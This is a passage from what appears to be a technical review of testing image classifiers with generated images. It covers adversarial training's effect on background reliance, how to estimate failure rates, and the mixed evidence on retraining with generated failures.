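If shape and background always agree in the training images, the classifier can use the shape alone, with weights of 1 and 0, or use both, with weights of ½ and ½. Using both reduces the L2 attacker's effect from ε to 0.71ε, so training against that attacker encourages the classifier to rely on the background too. The L∞ attacker's effect stays at ε, and relying on the background reduces it only if the background feature has larger values than the shape feature. If they are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on the background alone gives the same weighted sum and cuts the effect to ε/3.

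*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023) supports Dunn and colleagues' explanation that these networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad features. Those include an object's surroundings as well as its shape.

*ImageNet-E* (2023) extends the evidence beyond backgrounds with 47,872 animal pictures, made by using a diffusion model to edit real photographs. Edits to background, size, position and direction lowered accuracy by an average of 19.0 percentage points for an adversarially trained ResNet50 and 15.7 for an ordinary one. The gap between the two networks was widest, at 8.0 points, for backgrounds edited to mislead a classifier, followed by changes of direction and position. But when an edit made the background simpler, the adversarially trained network lost less accuracy, 4.8 points compared with 7.3. Adversarially trained versions of other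 architectures were also less robust to changes of size than ordinary versions.

A smaller experiment in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) fits the pattern. On images with backgrounds chosen to mislead, an adversarially trained ResNet50 classified 12.3% correctly, compared with 22.3% for an ordinary ResNet50.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows theoretically that training on L∞ perturbations can reduce a classifier's reliance on a misleading feature when the bias in the data is moderate. It can also help when the bias is severe, if the relevant feature is easy to learn. The paper's experiments used artificial data and simple classifiers, so they don't overturn the results on photographs. But they suggest that adversarial training doesn't inevitably cause the harm, which would also fit the mixed results for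 L∞-trained networks.

### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

Suppose classifier A's only fault is that it mislabels every palace in thick fog, and such palaces make up one in 10,000 of the images it receives in use. Classifier B mislabels 3% of all images. A tester runs a search from 500 palace seeds on each classifier. The search finds 480 true failures on A, by adding fog, and 300 on B. Yet in 10,000 ordinary images, A makes about one mistake and B about 300.

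The number of failing images measures how easily the search finds a failure, which depends on the generator, the seeds and the computing time as well as on the classifier. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for inputs that cause errors, from operational testing, which estimates performance on data from actual use. Most generated tests are debug tests.

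To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs images from the classifier's intended use. *DeepSample* (2024) defines the true failure rate over a collection of N such images as

θ = (1/N) · (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

where z is 1 for an image the classifier gets wrong and 0 for one it gets right. The tester can't afford to label all N images, but can draw a random sample, have people label it and divide the number of errors by the sample size. If the true rate is about 1%, estimating it to within 0.3 percentage points takes roughly 4,200 labelled images.

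A random sample of normal use contains few failures for a developer to study, but tests that expose many failures don't represent normal use. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) describes this dilemma and proposes sampling suspicious images more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. *DeepSample* develops this approach further.

For example, suppose a classifier has low confidence on 5% of the images from its intended use. The tester labels 200 of these and 200 of the rest, and finds 60 errors in the first group (30%) and 2 in the second (1%). Dividing all 62 errors by 400 would give 15.5%, which is far too high. Weighting each group by its share of normal use gives

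0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.45%

The margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 images would have a margin of about 1.5 points but would contain only about ten errors.

This correction works because the tester knows each image's probability of entering the sample, and that probability is never zero. A search through a generator meets neither condition. Nobody knows how often the image it finds would occur in use, and it cannot find any kind of image that the generator dropped during training. Randomly generated images avoid the bias of the search, but they still follow the generator's mixture of images, which can differ from the mixture in use.

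### Whether an unrealistic failure matters

Unrealistic images don't belong in an estimated failure rate, because the classifier will never receive them. They can still reveal a feature that misleads the classifier. Dunn and colleagues argue this with the example of an odd-looking palace that the classifier labels a "castle" when clouds are added.

That argument requires the odd appearance to be the same before and after the change. As a check, *ImageNet-E* sent photographs through the diffusion model without editing them, which lowered an ordinary ResNet50's accuracy by 2.0 points. Making the background more complex lowered it by 13.4 points, so the diffusion model's own flaws explain only a small part of that drop.

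The classifier may rely on clouds only when the generator has smeared the walls and windows that it would normally use. The fault would then be real but rare in sharp photographs. A tester who suspects clouds can check this by collecting 50 photographs of palaces under cloudy skies, which is much easier than searching millions of photographs for an unknown fault. If the classifier gets those right about as often as palaces under clear skies, the fault deserves a low priority.

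### Whether retraining on the failures helps

Retraining on generated failures usually improves results on more images of the same kind. Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of their ResNet50 on a mixture of 80% real faces and 20% generated ones. Its accuracy at detecting glasses rose from 93.5% to 100% on held-out generated faces and stayed at 99.7% on real ones. Accuracy on real faces had almost no room to improve, so the experiment can't show whether retraining helps on images the generator didn't make.

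Gains on real photographs are usually small. *SafeFix* starts from groups of real images on which the classifier does badly, such as faces with red hair, and generates more training images of those groups. Adding 1,000 of these images raised accuracy at detecting lipstick by 0.9 to 2.6 points, depending on the classifier, and adding 10,000 gave no larger gain. Three methods that added 1,000 generated faces without targeting a weakness mostly raised accuracy by less than 0.6 points. But one of them, which generated partly covered faces, raised a vision transformer's accuracy by 2.4 points, nearly as much as *SafeFix* did.

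The improvements on the targeted groups look larger but are measured on few images. In a ten-class version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.8% on pink objects and from 65.9% to 75.6% on objects with a fabric texture. Those percentages are consistent with five more correct answers out of 103 and as few as four more out of 41. *SafeFix* also uses the same validation images to choose the weak groups and to measure the improvement. If the classifier did badly on a group partly by chance, its accuracy on that group will tend to rise after any retraining.

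Choosing the right group still seems to matter. One lipstick classifier had a diagnosed weakness on faces with yellow hair, and adding such faces raised its accuracy on that group by 5.1 points. Adding faces with red hair, which were rare but not a weakness, lowered its accuracy on that group by 0.8 points.

Two other studies from 2025 report gains on tasks where a network labels every pixel. Both use mean intersection over union (mIoU), which averages the overlap between predicted and correct regions and equals 1 when they match exactly. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) reports that retraining on images found by a search raised the median mIoU by 0.05 to 0.06 on a test set of Martian terrain. For driving scenes, *DILLEMA* reports that mIoU rose from 85.3% to 88.8% on the original test set and from 72.5% to 80.3% on generated images. Pedestrian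 recognition rose from 38% to 62%.

*DILLEMA* also reports a 20% improvement for a ResNet18 on the original ImageNet tests. A ResNet18 normally classifies about 70% of ImageNet correctly, so a 20% relative gain would bring this small network close to EfficientNet-B4's 85%. Most of the improvement is more likely due to a poorly trained starting network than to the added images.

Wrong labels may explain why retraining on failing images sometimes lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on the failing images they made with StyleGAN raised accuracy on ordinary scene photographs from 88.9% to 89.5%. Training on failing images made with Song and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on ordinary images of digits, house numbers and faces by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the drop to lower image quality. But people confirmed the labels of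 about 99% of the StyleGAN images, compared with 84% to 91% of Song and colleagues' targeted failures, so the classifier probably also learned more wrong labels from Song and colleagues' images.

*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) retrains a detector of AI-generated pictures on generated pictures that the detector mistook for real ones. Their correct label is "generated" whatever they show, so this task avoids the problem of uncertain labels. The first round of retraining raised average balanced accuracy by 14.6 points, and two more rounds added only 1.3 and 0.7. The large first gain is encouraging, but it may not carry over to tasks where someone has to decide what the picture shows.

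The choice of generator also matters. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) compares two ways of correcting a pet classifier's bias against certain breeds. Adding images from a GAN made the bias worse, which the study attributes to mode collapse when the GAN had very few training examples. Adding images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion corrected the bias almost as well as rendered 3D models had. These images were not found by searching for failures, but a search using the same GAN would have been limited to the same narrow range of images.

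Once a tester has identified a fault, fixing it may not require generated images. *ImageNet-E* showed that a ResNet50 was sensitive to backgrounds, then retrained the network while randomly swapping the backgrounds of real training photographs. Only 8,781 photographs had the outlines needed for this, yet accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images rose from 77.5% to 79.0%.
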